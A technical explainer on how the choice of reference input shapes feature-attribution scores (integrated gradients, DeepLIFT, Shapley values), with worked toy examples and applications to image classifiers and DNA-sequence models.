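# Choosing reference inputs for attribution in images, DNA and text

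## What an attribution score is a difference from

Feature attribution methods explain a single output of a machine-learning model. Each method takes a trained model, one input, and one number that the model computes from that input, usually the logit of a class (the raw score that the model later converts into a probability). It then gives each part of the input a score that measures how much that part contributed to the number. The parts are the pixels of a photograph, the letters of a DNA sequence, or the tokens of a text (words or pieces of words). The full set of scores is called the attribution.

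Researchers use attributions to find out what a model relies on. In *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017) trained a model to sort questions by the type of answer they need and attributed its outputs to the words. "How many" scored high in questions with numeric answers, as it should. The name "charles" also scored high in a yes/no question, because of an accident of the training data.

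The word "contributed" implies a comparison. Sundararajan and colleagues point out that when people blame an outcome on a cause, they compare it, usually implicitly, with what would have happened without that cause. To make this comparison for a model, someone has to choose a second input that represents the cause's absence. This input is the reference, which many papers call the baseline.

### Why the gradient is not enough

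The obvious alternative to using a reference is the gradient, but it describes only the model's behaviour at the input itself. The gradient is the rate at which the output changes when one part of the input changes by a tiny amount and the rest stays fixed. Standard software computes it for every part in one backward pass through the network, which takes very little computation.

*Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences* (Shrikumar, Greenside and Kundaje, 2017), which introduced the attribution method DeepLIFT, describes a small network where gradients and the removal of single inputs both fail to show which inputs matter. Two inputs, i₁ and i₂, feed a hidden unit h = max(0, 1 − i₁ − i₂), and the output is y = 1 − h. The output therefore rises with the sum of the inputs until the sum reaches 1, then stays at 1. When i₁ = i₂ = 1, a tiny change to either input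 leaves the output unchanged, so both gradients are zero. Setting either input to 0 while the other stays at 1 also leaves the output at 1. By both tests, neither input matters, but setting both inputs to 0 lowers the output to 0.

This is called saturation. The inputs have already had their full effect, and only a comparison with a more distant point, such as (0, 0), shows that effect.

### The total that the scores divide

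Write f for the function that the model computes, x for the explained input, r for the reference, n for the number of parts and Cᵢ for the score of part i. The property that ties these together is

C₁ + C₂ + … + Cₙ = f(x) − f(r)

The attribution scores add up to the difference between the model's output for the explained input and its output for the reference r. Shrikumar and colleagues call this property summation-to-delta; "completeness", "efficiency" and "local accuracy" are other names for essentially the same thing. Changing r changes the total that the scores divide, even when the model and the explained input stay the same. In their survey and taxonomy, *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (July 2026), Sarpong and Commey state that every additive method (roughly, every method that aims to make its scores add up this way) requires a reference, implicitly or explicitly.

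The equation determines only the total. Three methods for dividing that total recur in the literature, and each uses the reference in a different place.

Integrated gradients, the method of Sundararajan and colleagues, averages gradients along a straight line:

Cᵢ = (xᵢ − rᵢ) × ∫₀¹ [∂f(r + α(x − r)) / ∂xᵢ] dα

Here xᵢ and rᵢ are the values of part i in the input and in the reference. The number α runs from 0 to 1, and r + α(x − r) is the point that fraction of the way from the reference to the input. The expression in square brackets is the gradient for part i at that point, and the integral averages it over the line. The reference therefore sets both where the line starts and the factor xᵢ − rᵢ in front of the integral, so a part with the same value in the input and the reference scores zero. In practice, programs approximate the integral by averaging the gradient at about 20 to 300 points,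 and the user should check that the scores add up to nearly f(x) − f(r). In the saturated network, with (0, 0) as the reference, the gradient for each input is 1 over the first half of the line and 0 over the second, so the average is ½ and each input scores ½.

DeepLIFT gets by with a single backward pass. It first runs the reference through the network and records the value of every unit, then does the same with the actual input, and then works backwards through the differences. For a unit that applies a nonlinear function to a single number, its Rescale rule defines a multiplier:

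m = Δout / Δin

Δin is the change in the number going into the unit between the reference and the actual input, and Δout is the change in the number coming out. The multiplier, Δout/Δin, is the slope of the straight line between the reference and actual points on the unit's curve, whereas a gradient is the slope at one point. For a linear step, the multiplier is the weight. DeepLIFT multiplies the multipliers along each route from an input part to the output, adds up the products, and multiplies the sum by xᵢ − rᵢ to get the score. In the saturated network, the hidden unit's input falls from 1 to −1 and its output falls from 1 to 0, so its multiplier is (−1)/(−2) = ½. The weights before and after the unit are both −1, so they cancel, and each input again scores ½.

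The Shapley value is much older. The mathematician Lloyd Shapley devised it in 1953 for dividing the winnings of a cooperative game among its players. Applied to a model, it starts at the reference and switches the parts one at a time to their actual values, in some order. The score of part i is the change in output at the moment when part i switches, averaged over all possible orders:

Cᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

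The sum runs over every set S of parts that does not contain i, including the empty set. |S| is the number of parts in S, and the exclamation mark means factorial (3! = 3 × 2 × 1). The first bracket is the share of orders in which exactly the parts in S come before part i. In the second bracket, v(S) is the model's output on a hybrid input in which the parts in S have their actual values and all the others have their reference values. The score depends on the reference through these hybrids. In the saturated network, the first input to switch raises the output by 1 and the second adds nothing, so averaging over both orders again gives each input ½.

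Exact Shapley values need 2ⁿ hybrids, too many for a photograph, so most software estimates them. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, showed that DeepLIFT has the same additive form, in which adding the scores to f(r) gives the network's output. They treat DeepLIFT as an approximation of Shapley values that assumes the parts are independent and the network is linear.

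The methods do not always agree as they do here. For f = min(x₁, x₂) at (1, 3) with a reference of (0, 0), integrated gradients gives the whole difference to x₁, while the Shapley value gives ½ to each input. Sundararajan and colleagues concede that preferring one result is "somewhat subjective". Both methods still divide the same total of 1, which changes only if the reference does.

### One model, three references

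For example, the function f = 2a + b outputs 10 at a = 3, b = 4. Because f is linear, integrated gradients, DeepLIFT and the Shapley value all give the same scores for a given reference, so the scores in the table below differ only because the reference changes.

| Reference (a, b) | Output at the reference | Difference to divide | Score of a | Score of b |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 0 | 10 | 6 | 4 |
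| (3, 0) | 6 | 4 | 0 | 4 |
| (5, 0) | 10 | 0 | −4 | 4 |

With (0, 0) as the reference, a accounts for 6 of the 10 points. With (3, 0) as the reference, a gets a score of 0, because it has the same value in both inputs and so cannot explain any difference between them. Both scores are correct, but for different questions. The first question is why the output is 10 instead of what it would be with a and b both absent. The second is what b added, given that a was 3 anyway.

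The last row shows what a negative score means. According to the README of the DeepLIFT code repository, reproduced on Ecosyste.ms' *DeepLIFT* page, an input with a negative score moved the output below its value at the reference. Unimportant inputs, by contrast, have scores near zero. Here the input a scores −4, despite its positive weight, because its value of 3 is below its reference value of 5. The two scores in this row cancel, so a total of zero does not mean that the inputs had no effect.

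Gradient × input, a popular shortcut that multiplies each part's gradient by its value, gives the scores in the first row, 2 × 3 = 6 and 1 × 4 = 4. Shrikumar and colleagues note that the shortcut implicitly uses a reference of all zeros, here (0, 0), since a part's value is also its difference from zero. It is also a crude approximation, because it takes one gradient at the input and assumes that the slope stays the same all the way back to zero. Shrikumar and colleagues give the example of a unit that outputs max(0, x − 10). When x is just above 10, the output is just above 0, yet gradient × input gives x a score slightly over 10 and assigns −10 to the network's constant term. DeepLIFT, with zero as an explicit reference, gives x a score equal to the small increase in output.

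In a linear function, changing the reference value of one part doesn't affect the score of another. This no longer holds when the parts interact. Sarpong and Commey use the example f = x₁x₂ at (1, 1). With the reference (0, 0), integrated gradients gives each part a score of ½. With the reference (1, 0), it gives 0 to x₁ and 1 to x₂. The score of x₂ doubles even though its own reference value stays at 0, because the reference value of x₁ has changed. Nearly all parts interact in real networks, so one cannot judge a reference part by part.

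Koenen and Wright (2024), in *Toward Understanding the Disagreement Problem in Neural Network Feature Attribution*, ran the comparison on a trained network. They generated data from a formula in which one variable, with an average of 2, adds its own value to the result. That variable's scores centre on about 2 when the reference is all zeros, but shift down towards zero when the reference is the average of each variable, so a case with a typical value scores almost zero. Koenen and Wright argue that much of the well-known disagreement between attribution methods arises because the methods measure effects from different starting points, and users then rank them as if they all measured the same thing.

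### Three rules for choosing

If different references suit different questions, no single reference is right for all of them. The 2017 DeepLIFT paper lists how to compute a good reference from data among its open questions, and the DeepLIFT README still describes choosing optimal references as an open problem. The literature offers three pieces of advice.

The first is the question Shrikumar and colleagues use as a guide: "what am I interested in measuring differences against?" They add that the answer depends on knowledge of the domain, so the user still has to choose the reference.

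According to the README on Ecosyste.ms, a reference should keep the properties that the user does not care about and scramble the ones that the user does care about. This follows from the formulas above, because whatever the input and reference share drops out, so the scores describe only what differs between them. In the table, (3, 0) is the reference for somebody who cares about b and not about a.

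Sundararajan and colleagues start from the output instead, and recommend checking that the model's score at the reference is near zero. If f(r) is about 0, the attribution scores add up to about f(x), and a reader can treat them as shares of the output and ignore the reference. They recognise that this check is not sufficient, because a tiny, deliberately designed change to a photograph of a microscope can produce an image with an "elephant" score of zero, and an attribution against that image would pick up artefacts of the tampering. So they also want the reference to convey "a complete absence of signal".

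These rules can conflict. Suppose an insurer's model sets premiums, and a driver wants to know why hers went up this year. The guiding question gives last year's record as the reference. So does keep-and-scramble, since everything that stayed the same drops out and the scores cover what changed. But the output at that reference is last year's premium, which is far from zero. The near-zero rule would require a record with a premium of almost nothing, and the scores would then explain the driver's entire premium, including the part she was already paying and did not ask about. The same conflict appears in the table, where keep-and-scramble selects (3, 0), with an output of 6, and the near-zero rule selects (0, 0).

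When the question and the preference for a near-zero output point to different references, the reference should be chosen to fit the question, because the question determines what the scores are about. A near-zero output only makes the scores easier to read, and an output far from zero at the reference is not a problem as long as readers are told its value.

The near-zero rule also depends on the output scale, because a reference with a probability of zero is a very different input from one with a logit of zero. Sundararajan and colleagues state their method for outputs between 0 and 1, such as probabilities. Shrikumar and colleagues prefer to explain logits, because a probability flattens out near 1 and distorts the scores. In their example, the logit is the sum of two inputs, both 0 in the reference, where the probability is 0.5. On the probability scale, the first input scores 0.5 at (50,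 0) but only 0.25 at (100, 100), although its contribution to the logit has doubled. Explaining logits avoids this distortion, but a logit of 0 means that a two-class model is undecided, while a probability of 1% corresponds to a logit of about −4.6.

The README describes a milder check that still works despite all this, which is running the model on the reference and seeing whether the output is what one expects. For the driver, the expected output would be last year's premium.

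### Averaging over several references

Often no single input represents the comparison the user has in mind. For example, "compared with a typical customer" describes a whole population. The user can then compute the scores against each of several references and average them, as Shrikumar and colleagues do for DNA with shuffled copies of the sequence. Summation-to-delta still holds, so the averaged scores add up to f(x) minus the average output over the references. With f = 2a + b, the input (3, 4) and the two references (0, 0) and (3, 0), the averaged scores are 3 for a and 4 for b. They add up to 7, which is the output of 10 minus the average reference output of 3.

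References can also come from the training data. Lundberg and Lee use this idea in their Shapley-based scores, which start from the model's expected output when no part of the input is known.

Averaging the references first and running the method once gives the same scores as averaging the results of separate runs if the model is linear, but can give different scores for other models. For example, for f = x₁x₂ at (1, 1), integrated gradients gives scores of 0 and 1 against the reference (1, 0) and scores of 1 and 0 against (0, 1), so the average is ½ each. The average of the two references is (½, ½), where the output is already ¼, so only ¾ is left to divide and x₁ and x₂ score ⅜ each. An average of real inputs may also be an input that could never occur.

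Averaging scores over several references has two drawbacks. First, running time grows with the number of references, so DeepLIFT's speed advantage over integrated gradients matters most here. Second, opposite effects can cancel. For the function 2a + b at a = 3, the input a scores 6 against a reference with a = 0 and −6 against one with a = 6. The average is 0, even though the output depends on a. The spread of the scores is therefore worth checking before relying on the mean.

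Averaging over references still requires choosing which collection of references to use. All customers, customers of the same age, and last year's customers would each give a different set of scores.

### References unlike the training data

Training shapes a model's output on inputs that resemble the training data. On other inputs, called out-of-distribution, the output may be more or less arbitrary. An out-of-distribution reference r is a risk for attribution because f(r) is one of the two terms in the difference that the scores divide up.

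Suppose a model has learned 2a + b from data in which a and b are always above 1, and that at (0, 0), far from anything in the data, it happens to output 7. The scores at (3, 4) will then add up to exactly 3 instead of 10, because summation-to-delta holds even when the output at the reference is meaningless. The near-zero check can't rule this problem out, since an arbitrary output can happen to be close to zero.

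A sensible reference does not remove the problem entirely, because the methods also evaluate the model at points between the reference and the input. Calculating Shapley values involves running the model on hybrids of the two. If two parts always have equal values in the training data, a hybrid that switches only one of them is unlike any input in that data. Sundararajan and colleagues raise this against Shapley values and speculate that it could produce artefacts. Their own method can have the same problem, since Sarpong and Commey point out that the first part of the straight line from an all-zero reference can lie outside the region that the training data covers.

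It is well established that unnatural inputs can make explanations misleading, but how much they do so in an ordinary model is hard to say in general. Sarpong and Commey describe work by Slack and colleagues, who trained models that discriminated on realistic inputs but not on the unnatural ones that two popular explanation methods generate, so the explanations did not reveal the discrimination. One remedy is to fill in the switched-off parts with plausible values from a second, generative model, but then somebody has to validate that model too.

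This risk conflicts with the advice to use a complete absence of signal, because an input with no signal is usually atypical. Sundararajan and colleagues acknowledge that the zero vector they recommend for text is not a valid input. A real example from the data avoids that problem, but it has content of its own, which the scores will reflect.

### Reporting the reference

A score has no definite meaning without its reference, so a study that publishes scores should name the reference. Sarpong and Commey propose a ten-item checklist for papers that rely on additive attributions, and the third item is the reference. They want authors to state which single input they used or, if they averaged, which distribution the references came from and how many they drew. A sample entry for a credit-risk model does this in one line, giving the training distribution and 1,000 reference samples. Other items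 cover the exact output being explained, what counts as a part, how the method treats an absent part, and which known failures might apply. The checklist is their proposal and is not a community standard.

In their view, dependence on the reference is a defect only when researchers leave the reference unstated or present their scores as the canonical ones; otherwise it is how the method ought to behave. That seems right, though a clearly stated reference can still be a poor one. It would help if authors also gave f(r), which the item on references does not request. With that one extra number, readers can see what total the scores divide and whether the model's output at the reference is plausible.

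## Images: a black background or a blurred copy

A model receives a greyscale image as one brightness value per pixel, and a colour image as three, for red, green and blue. In the usual encoding, black is 0 and full brightness is 1 (or 255), so an all-black image is a vector of zeros. This makes it the easiest reference to construct, and it remains the default. Myana, Jha and Wu (2026), in *Entropy-Regularized Integrated Gradients for Stable Feature Attribution*, tested attribution methods on eleven image models. Their main comparison used a black reference for integrated gradients and related methods, "following standard practice". Whether black is a good choice depends on what black pixels represent in the data.

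### Digits, where black means no ink

MNIST is a widely used collection of scanned handwritten digits, each 28 × 28 pixels, in white on black. A black pixel is a place where the pen did not go, so Shrikumar and colleagues used an all-black reference. Their guiding question has a clear answer here because the scores compare a digit with an empty page.

In 2017 they tested the scores by erasing pixels to turn one digit into another. They trained a convolutional network that classified 99.2% of the test images correctly. To turn an 8 into a 3, they computed each pixel's score for the class "8" and subtracted its score for the class "3". A positive difference means that the pixel favours 8 over 3. They erased up to 157 pixels (20% of the image), starting with the largest difference and erasing only those with positive differences. Then they measured how far the log-odds had moved towards the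 new digit. The log-odds are the logarithm of the ratio between the two classes' probabilities, which in this kind of network equals the difference between the two logits. A bigger move means that the highest-scoring pixels were in the right strokes.

Across 1,000 test images, DeepLIFT outperformed the gradient-based methods when it used its RevealCancel rule, which handles positive and negative contributions to a unit separately. The simpler Rescale rule did less well. Integrated gradients performed about as well as gradient × input, which Shrikumar and colleagues take as a sign that saturation is uncommon on MNIST.

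This test compared methods, so it provides little evidence about whether another reference would have been better. DeepLIFT and integrated gradients both used the black image as their reference, and gradient × input uses it implicitly. Erasing a pixel also sets it to black, so the scores and the test share one definition of absence, which is fair if the question is which ink matters.

Even on MNIST, a black reference leaves out some of the evidence. An 8 contains most of the strokes of a 3, so the gaps on the left side of a 3 distinguish it from an 8. The pixels in those gaps score zero because they are black in both the image and the reference. To explain why the network chose 3 over 8, one could use an 8 as the reference, so that the missing strokes count as differences.

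### Photographs, where black is a colour

In a photograph, black pixels can belong to objects such as tyres and cats, or to shadows. The DeepLIFT supplement compares a black reference with a blurred copy of the image, using a model trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs of animals and vehicles. According to the README on Ecosyste.ms, the outlines of objects stand out with the blurred reference, while the results with the black one are more confusing, "possibly because the net is also highlighting color". This explanation is a guess from looking at one model's maps, but the formulas make it plausible.

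Integrated gradients and DeepLIFT both include the factor xᵢ − rᵢ in a pixel's score, and with a black reference this factor is the pixel's brightness. A black pixel therefore scores zero, however much the network depends on it. A pixel with a value of 0.05 gets a twentieth of the score of a pixel with a value of 1 and the same average gradient. Shapley values also give black pixels a score of zero, because replacing black with black leaves the input unchanged.

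If the reference is black, every pixel of a perfectly black cat on a white sofa scores zero. The scores must still add up to f(x) − f(r), so the entire difference is assigned to the sofa's pixels. A reader of the map could easily conclude that the model recognises cats from the sofa. Colour causes a related problem. A pure red pixel, (1, 0, 0), differs from black only in its red value, so the absence of green and blue scores zero, and the score for red mixes together brightness, hue and shape.

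A blurred copy removes most of this, because it keeps the colours and the rough layout and scrambles only the fine detail. Take a row of eight pixels that crosses an edge, and blur it by averaging each pixel with its two neighbours (the end pixels stay as they are):

- image: 0, 0, 0, 0, 1, 1, 1, 1
- blurred reference: 0, 0, 0, ⅓, ⅔, 1, 1, 1
- difference: 0, 0, 0, −⅓, ⅓, 0, 0, 0

Only the two pixels at the edge can receive a score. The outlines in the CIFAR-10 maps therefore come partly from the comparison itself, so they are weak evidence that the model relies on outlines. If any score was left to distribute, a network that recognised frogs only by a large patch of green would still get a map showing the frog's contour, because the green is also in the reference. By the same reasoning, a greyscale copy would be the natural reference for a question about colour, since it keeps the shapes.

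### A zero vector is not always black

Black pixels have the value zero only in some encodings. *The (Un)reliability of Saliency Methods* (Kindermans, Hooker and colleagues, 2017) based an experiment on this. The researchers trained a network on MNIST with pixel values from 0 to 1, then made a second network for the same images with 1 subtracted from every pixel, so that values ran from −1 to 0.

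The second network has the same weights. Only the constant terms (biases) in its first layer differ, and they cancel the shift. If a first-layer unit originally computes w·x + b, and m is the shift added to every image, the new bias is b − w·m. The unit then computes

w·(x + m) + b − w·m = w·x + b

and everything after it is unchanged. Both networks reach 98.3% accuracy and give identical outputs for corresponding images. Their gradients are identical too.

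Integrated gradients with a zero vector as the reference still produced different attributions for the two networks. In the first encoding, the background is 0 and full ink is 1, so the background scores zero. In the second, the background is −1 and full ink is 0, so the ink scores zero and the attribution goes to the background. When Kindermans and colleagues instead used a black image, filled with the smallest pixel value in the data, the attributions matched because the reference shifted with the images.

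That repair works only for a uniform shift. Kindermans and colleagues also added a checkerboard pattern to every image, again with biases that cancelled it. The checkerboard appeared in the attributions made against both the black image and the zero vector. With a more carefully constructed shift, they made a hand-drawn cat appear in the explanation of a digit.

This is at least as much a failure to keep the reference the same as a failure of the attribution methods, which is how Kindermans and colleagues present it. A zero vector means an empty page to the first network and a fully inked page to the second, so the two maps show attributions relative to different references. If the reference receives the same shift m as the image, then (x + m) − (r + m) = x − r, and the second network's output at every shifted point on the line from reference to image equals the first network's output at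 the original point. The attributions are then identical for any m, including the checkerboard and the cat. Kindermans and colleagues similarly note that normalising the data to undo the shift would have rescued many of the methods. The problem is harder when nobody has documented a model's preprocessing, because the user can't tell what a zero stands for.

Software for photographs often subtracts the average colour of the training set before the image enters the network. A vector of zeros then represents a flat greyish picture rather than a black one. The safe procedure is to create the reference as an ordinary image and preprocess it in the same way as the photograph.

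### Five alternatives to a constant colour

*Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines* (Sturmfels, Lundberg and Lee, 2020) is the most thorough comparison of image references from that period. They applied integrated gradients to Inception V4, a convolutional network that sorts ImageNet photographs into 1,000 classes. With a black reference, the black parts of a killer whale scored zero, and changing the reference to another colour gave pixels of that colour a zero score instead. They considered five other references, each with its own drawback.

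| Reference | How to make it | Drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum distance | Move every value to the far end of its range | Retains a lot of information about the image |
| Blurred copy | Average each pixel with its neighbours | Favours pixels that differ from their neighbours |
| Uniform noise | Draw each pixel value at random | Some pixels match the image by chance |
| Gaussian noise | Add random noise to the image itself | Some pixels match the image by chance |
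| Training images | Draw real photographs and average the scores | Needs more samples before the scores settle |

Averaging over many draws deals with the chance matches in the two noise references, but averaging helps less with constant colours. *Attribution in Scale and Space* (Xu, 2020) mentions earlier work that averaged the attributions against a black and a white image, so that neither colour would always score zero. But in a linear model with weight w, a pixel with value x scores wx against black and w(x − 1) against white. The average, w(x − ½), is the score against a plain grey reference, so mid-grey pixels score zero instead. Xu's method starts from a blurred image and sharpens it step by step. Xu describes it as needing no reference, though the blurred image at the start of the path serves much the same purpose.

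Sturmfels and colleagues compared the references on 1,000 correctly classified images by removing the highest-scoring pixels and recording how quickly the logit of the true class fell. They replaced the removed pixels with either an average value or their blurred counterparts. The training-image and uniform-noise references did well in both versions. The blurred reference did equally well when the test also blurred the pixels, which looks suspiciously like the agreement between scores and test on MNIST. In a second test, they removed a box around the centre of each map, and all the references performed about the same, only slightly better than random scores. They did not name a best reference.

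Sturmfels and colleagues also warn against choosing a reference because its maps look right. In one of their examples, the brightness of a patch in the top left corner of each MNIST image reveals the digit, and a network with over 99% accuracy relies heavily on that patch. A simple edge detector, which does not use the network at all, outlines the digit and looks more convincing than the correct attribution, which highlights the corner. The example also shows a weakness of the black reference that they do not discuss. The patch has brightness 255 × y/9 for digit y, so for the digit 0 it is black and would score zero against a black reference, even though the network relies on it.

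### Tests since 2025

The results above come from older networks, but researchers still disagree about which reference to use. *Enhancing Visual Feature Attribution via Weighted Integrated Gradients* (2025) starts from the premise that no universally neutral reference image exists, and that black, white, blurred and random references often give inconsistent explanations.

Some recent work changes the path from the reference to the image, not the reference. In *Spectral Integrated Gradients for Coarse-to-Fine Feature Attribution*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) replace the straight line of integrated gradients with a path that adds large structures before fine detail, and they report cleaner maps. Their scores still add up to f(x) − f(r), so a better path does not settle which reference to use.

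Tests that remove pixels, like the one Sturmfels and colleagues ran, are also hard to interpret, because something has to replace each removed pixel. In *Back to the Baseline*, Picard, Boissin and colleagues (2025) found that the choice of filling can change which attribution method scores best. They compared more than 15 methods on over 2,000 ImageNet images with ResNet50, and saw the same instability on a vision transformer. They also proved that the problem exists in a linear model. Integrated gradients and gradient × input are among the methods with the best possible score if the test fills removed pixels with zeros, but plain gradients are among the best if it adds uniform noise to the pixels instead. The proof is about methods, but the same caution applies to references, because a reference and a filling both define what it means for a pixel to be absent. A test with blurred fillings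 may therefore favor a blurred reference.

Picard and colleagues wanted a filling that removes information while keeping the image close to those the network was trained on. None of the existing fillings they tried did both, and neither did plausible content generated by a second model. With most of the fillings, the network confidently assigned a class even to an image made entirely of the filling. Anyone who uses such an image as a reference should therefore check the network's output on it, f(r), before reading the attribution scores, since that output may already strongly favour one class.

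Picard and colleagues propose using an optimisation procedure to find an "empty" image, one that brings every unit in the network's second-to-last layer to zero, so that the final layer has nothing to base a class on. They report a better trade-off with this image than with the other fillings. As a reference, though, it would suit the narrow question of what this network detects compared with detecting nothing. Each network would have its own empty image, so maps from two networks would no longer share a reference, and few readers could say what either image shows.

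## DNA: a reference built from expected letter frequencies

Every position in a DNA sequence holds one of four letters, A, C, G or T, and none of them stands for an empty position the way a blank background does in an image of a handwritten digit. A neutral reference for DNA therefore has to be constructed, and the simplest candidates put the same four numbers, one per letter, at every position.

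### How a network reads DNA

Cells control their genes partly through regulatory proteins, each of which binds to a short pattern of DNA letters called its motif. GATA1, for example, binds to sequences such as GATAA and GATTA. Because a motif can vary in this way, biologists usually describe it as a table that gives the probability of each letter at each position.

A network can learn to predict from the letters alone whether a protein will bind a stretch of DNA. Researchers then use attribution to find which motifs the network relies on. If high scores cluster on a sequence that biologists don't recognise, it may be the motif of a second protein that helps the first one bind.

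One-hot encoding converts each DNA letter into four numbers that the network can take as input. In the order A, C, G, T, the letter A becomes (1, 0, 0, 0), C becomes (0, 1, 0, 0), G becomes (0, 0, 1, 0) and T becomes (0, 0, 0, 1). A sequence of 200 letters therefore becomes 800 numbers. An attribution method gives each number a score, and the score of a position is the sum of its four scores.

### A simulation with known answers

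In real DNA, nobody knows every letter that should score highly. Shrikumar and colleagues therefore tested DeepLIFT on artificial sequences in which they had placed the motifs themselves. They generated sequences of 200 letters, drawing each letter independently with probability 0.3 each for A and T and 0.2 each for C and G. Then they inserted motifs for two proteins, GATA1 and TAL1, at random, non-overlapping positions.

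A quarter of the sequences contained both motifs, a quarter only GATA1, a quarter only TAL1, and a quarter neither. *DeepExplainer Genomics Example*, a tutorial for the SHAP software library, uses the same data and specifies one to three copies of each motif present in a sequence. One network learned to predict whether each sequence contained GATA1, whether it contained TAL1, and whether it contained both.

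Shrikumar and colleagues used (0.3, 0.2, 0.2, 0.3) as the reference at every position. They had drawn the background letters with these probabilities, so the reference is the average of all possible background sequences. With this reference, the answer to their guiding question is "DNA that contains no inserted motif".

To check the scores, they found the five stretches in each test sequence that best matched each motif and added up the scores of the letters in each stretch. They rated each match by its log-odds, the logarithm of how many times more probable the stretch is under the motif's table than under the background frequencies. If the scores are good, TAL1 matches should have a high total for the TAL1 question and a low one for the GATA1 question, and the total should rise with the strength of the match. For the question about both motifs, matches to either motif should have high totals,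 and higher ones when the other motif is also present.

DeepLIFT came closest to this pattern when it used the RevealCancel rule in the network's last layer and the simpler Rescale rule in the two convolutional layers before it. Its scores rose gradually with the strength of the match. Gradient × input scores jumped at a log-odds of about 7 and hardly differed between stronger matches. Methods with this jump can score chance matches far too highly, such as the word CAGTTG in one sequence, which weakly resembled the TAL1 word CAGATG. Guided backpropagation, a variant of the gradient that discards negative signals during the backward pass, also gave TAL1 positive scores for the GATA1 question.

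The question about both motifs was the hardest. Gradient × input, integrated gradients and DeepLIFT with only the Rescale rule sometimes gave a strong TAL1 match a total attribution of zero or less, even though the answer depended on it. A likely reason is that a network that detects two things together behaves somewhat like the earlier example min(x₁, x₂), where integrated gradients gave all the credit to one input. The RevealCancel rule divides the credit between the inputs, and DeepLIFT missed none of the strong TAL1 matches when it used that rule in the last layer.

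Like the digit test, this experiment compared methods under a single reference, even for gradient × input, so it cannot show that expected frequencies work better than another reference. The simulation also suits this reference unusually well, because the background letters were drawn independently with known probabilities. Shrikumar and colleagues also report sensible results with shuffled sequences as references. *Towards More Realistic Simulated Datasets for Benchmarking Deep Learning Models* (Prakash, Shrikumar and Kundaje, 2023) later compared alternative references directly.

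### What the reference does to each letter

A linear score shows what the frequency reference changes. Suppose a model multiplies the four numbers at one position by weights w_A, w_C, w_G and w_T and adds up the results. Let p_A, p_C, p_G and p_T be the frequencies in the reference. Integrated gradients, DeepLIFT and the Shapley value (with each position as one part) all give the position this score:

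score = w(letter present) − (p_A w_A + p_C w_C + p_G w_G + p_T w_T)

The term in brackets is the average weight of a background letter, so a letter gets credit only for the amount by which its weight exceeds that average.

If the weight is 2 for G and 0 for the other letters, the bracket is 0.2 × 2 = 0.4 with the frequencies from the simulation. A G scores 2 − 0.4 = 1.6, and any other letter scores 0 − 0.4 = −0.4. The table compares this reference with two other common ones, a frequency of 0.25 for each letter and all zeros. The last column assumes that G makes up 20% of the background, as in the simulation.

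| Reference (A, C, G, T) | Score of a G | Score of any other letter | Average score in background DNA |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0.3, 0.2, 0.2, 0.3) | 1.6 | −0.4 | 0 |
| (0.25, 0.25, 0.25, 0.25) | 1.5 | −0.5 | −0.1 |
| (0, 0, 0, 0) | 2 | 0 | 0.4 |

If a model has these weights at all 200 positions, a typical background sequence with 40 Gs scores a total of 40 × 1.6 − 160 × 0.4 = 0 against the background frequencies and 80 against all zeros. Both totals are correct, but only the first shows that the sequence is ordinary.

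The score of −0.4 is a penalty for "not G". It is useful when the absence of a letter counts as evidence, such as when a researcher wants to know why a protein does not bind a sequence that almost contains its motif. The letter that breaks the motif gets a negative score, whereas with an all-zeros reference it scores 0, the same as a letter that has no effect on the output. The penalty can mislead when the researcher only wants to see which of the letters present raise the output. If G slightly raises the output at many positions, small negative scores will appear across the map, and a reader could mistake them for a pattern that discourages binding.

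In this linear model, the choice of reference doesn't affect how much a mutation at a single position changes the score. Changing a G to an A lowers the score from 1.6 to −0.4 against the background frequencies and from 2 to 0 against all zeros. Both drops equal 2, the change in the model's output.

Plotting software can accidentally omit the penalty. When the letter is A, the −0.4 belongs to the G number, which is 0 in the sequence and 0.2 in the reference. A plot that shows only the score for the letter present will display 0 at this position, and the displayed scores will no longer add up to f(x) − f(r). The software should add the four scores at each position and plot the total.

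Frequencies also affect how much credit each letter in a motif gets. A unit might detect the word GATA by counting matching letters, subtracting 3 and setting negative results to 0, so that it outputs 1 for GATA and 0 for anything else. With the background frequencies as the reference, the expected number of matches is 0.2 + 0.3 + 0.3 + 0.3 = 1.1, so the result of the subtraction rises from −1.9 for the reference to 1 for GATA. DeepLIFT's Rescale rule divides the output difference of 1 by this rise of 2.9. The G then scores 0.8/2.9, or about 0.28, and each of the other letters scores 0.7/2.9, or about 0.24. The G gets slightly more credit because it is less likely to occur by chance. With a uniform or an all-zero reference, each letter scores 0.25.

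### Equal frequencies and unknown letters

A reference of 0.25 for each letter represents complete ignorance about which letter is at a position. Srivastava, Aydin and colleagues (2021) used it in *An interpretable bimodal neural network characterizes the sequence and preexisting chromatin predictors* to study Ascl1, a protein that helps turn cells into neurons. Part of their model takes 500-letter sequences as input. They applied integrated gradients with a reference of (0.25, 0.25, 0.25, 0.25) at all 500 positions, cut out 20 letters around each peak in the scores, and searched these pieces for recurring patterns. They found the known Ascl1 motif, CAGCTG or CAGGTG, and a motif for a different family of proteins. The second motif suggests that Ascl1 binds some of its sites together with a partner or where that partner has already bound.

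Srivastava and colleagues also used the uniform sequence as a background for testing the Ascl1 motif. They inserted the motif with various neighbouring letters, left every other position at 0.25, and ran the model. The output varied substantially with the neighbours. The uniform background prevents other letters from influencing the result by chance, as they could in ordinary DNA. However, nearly the whole input then consists of values that were absent from the model's training data.

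A second application is *Mechanisms underlying divergent responses of genetically distinct macrophages to IL-4* (2021). Hoeksema, Shen and colleagues looked for genetic differences between mouse strains that alter the activity of enhancers, stretches of DNA that boost nearby genes. They ran DeepLIFT with a uniform reference on sequences of 300 letters, took the absolute values of the scores, and marked the 60 highest-scoring positions in each sequence as likely to matter. Near one gene, 4 of the 14 differences in two of the strains fell on marked positions. Across all the enhancers, differences at high-scoring positions were most over-represented in those whose activity varied most between strains.

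When positions are ranked by absolute score, the choice of reference affects which ones rank highly. In the linear example, a letter other than G has an absolute score of 0.5 against the uniform reference but 0 against the all-zeros reference. A position where a mutation to G would raise activity can therefore rank highly only against the uniform reference. This is a reason to use a reference that gives unfavourable letters negative scores when searching for influential mutations.

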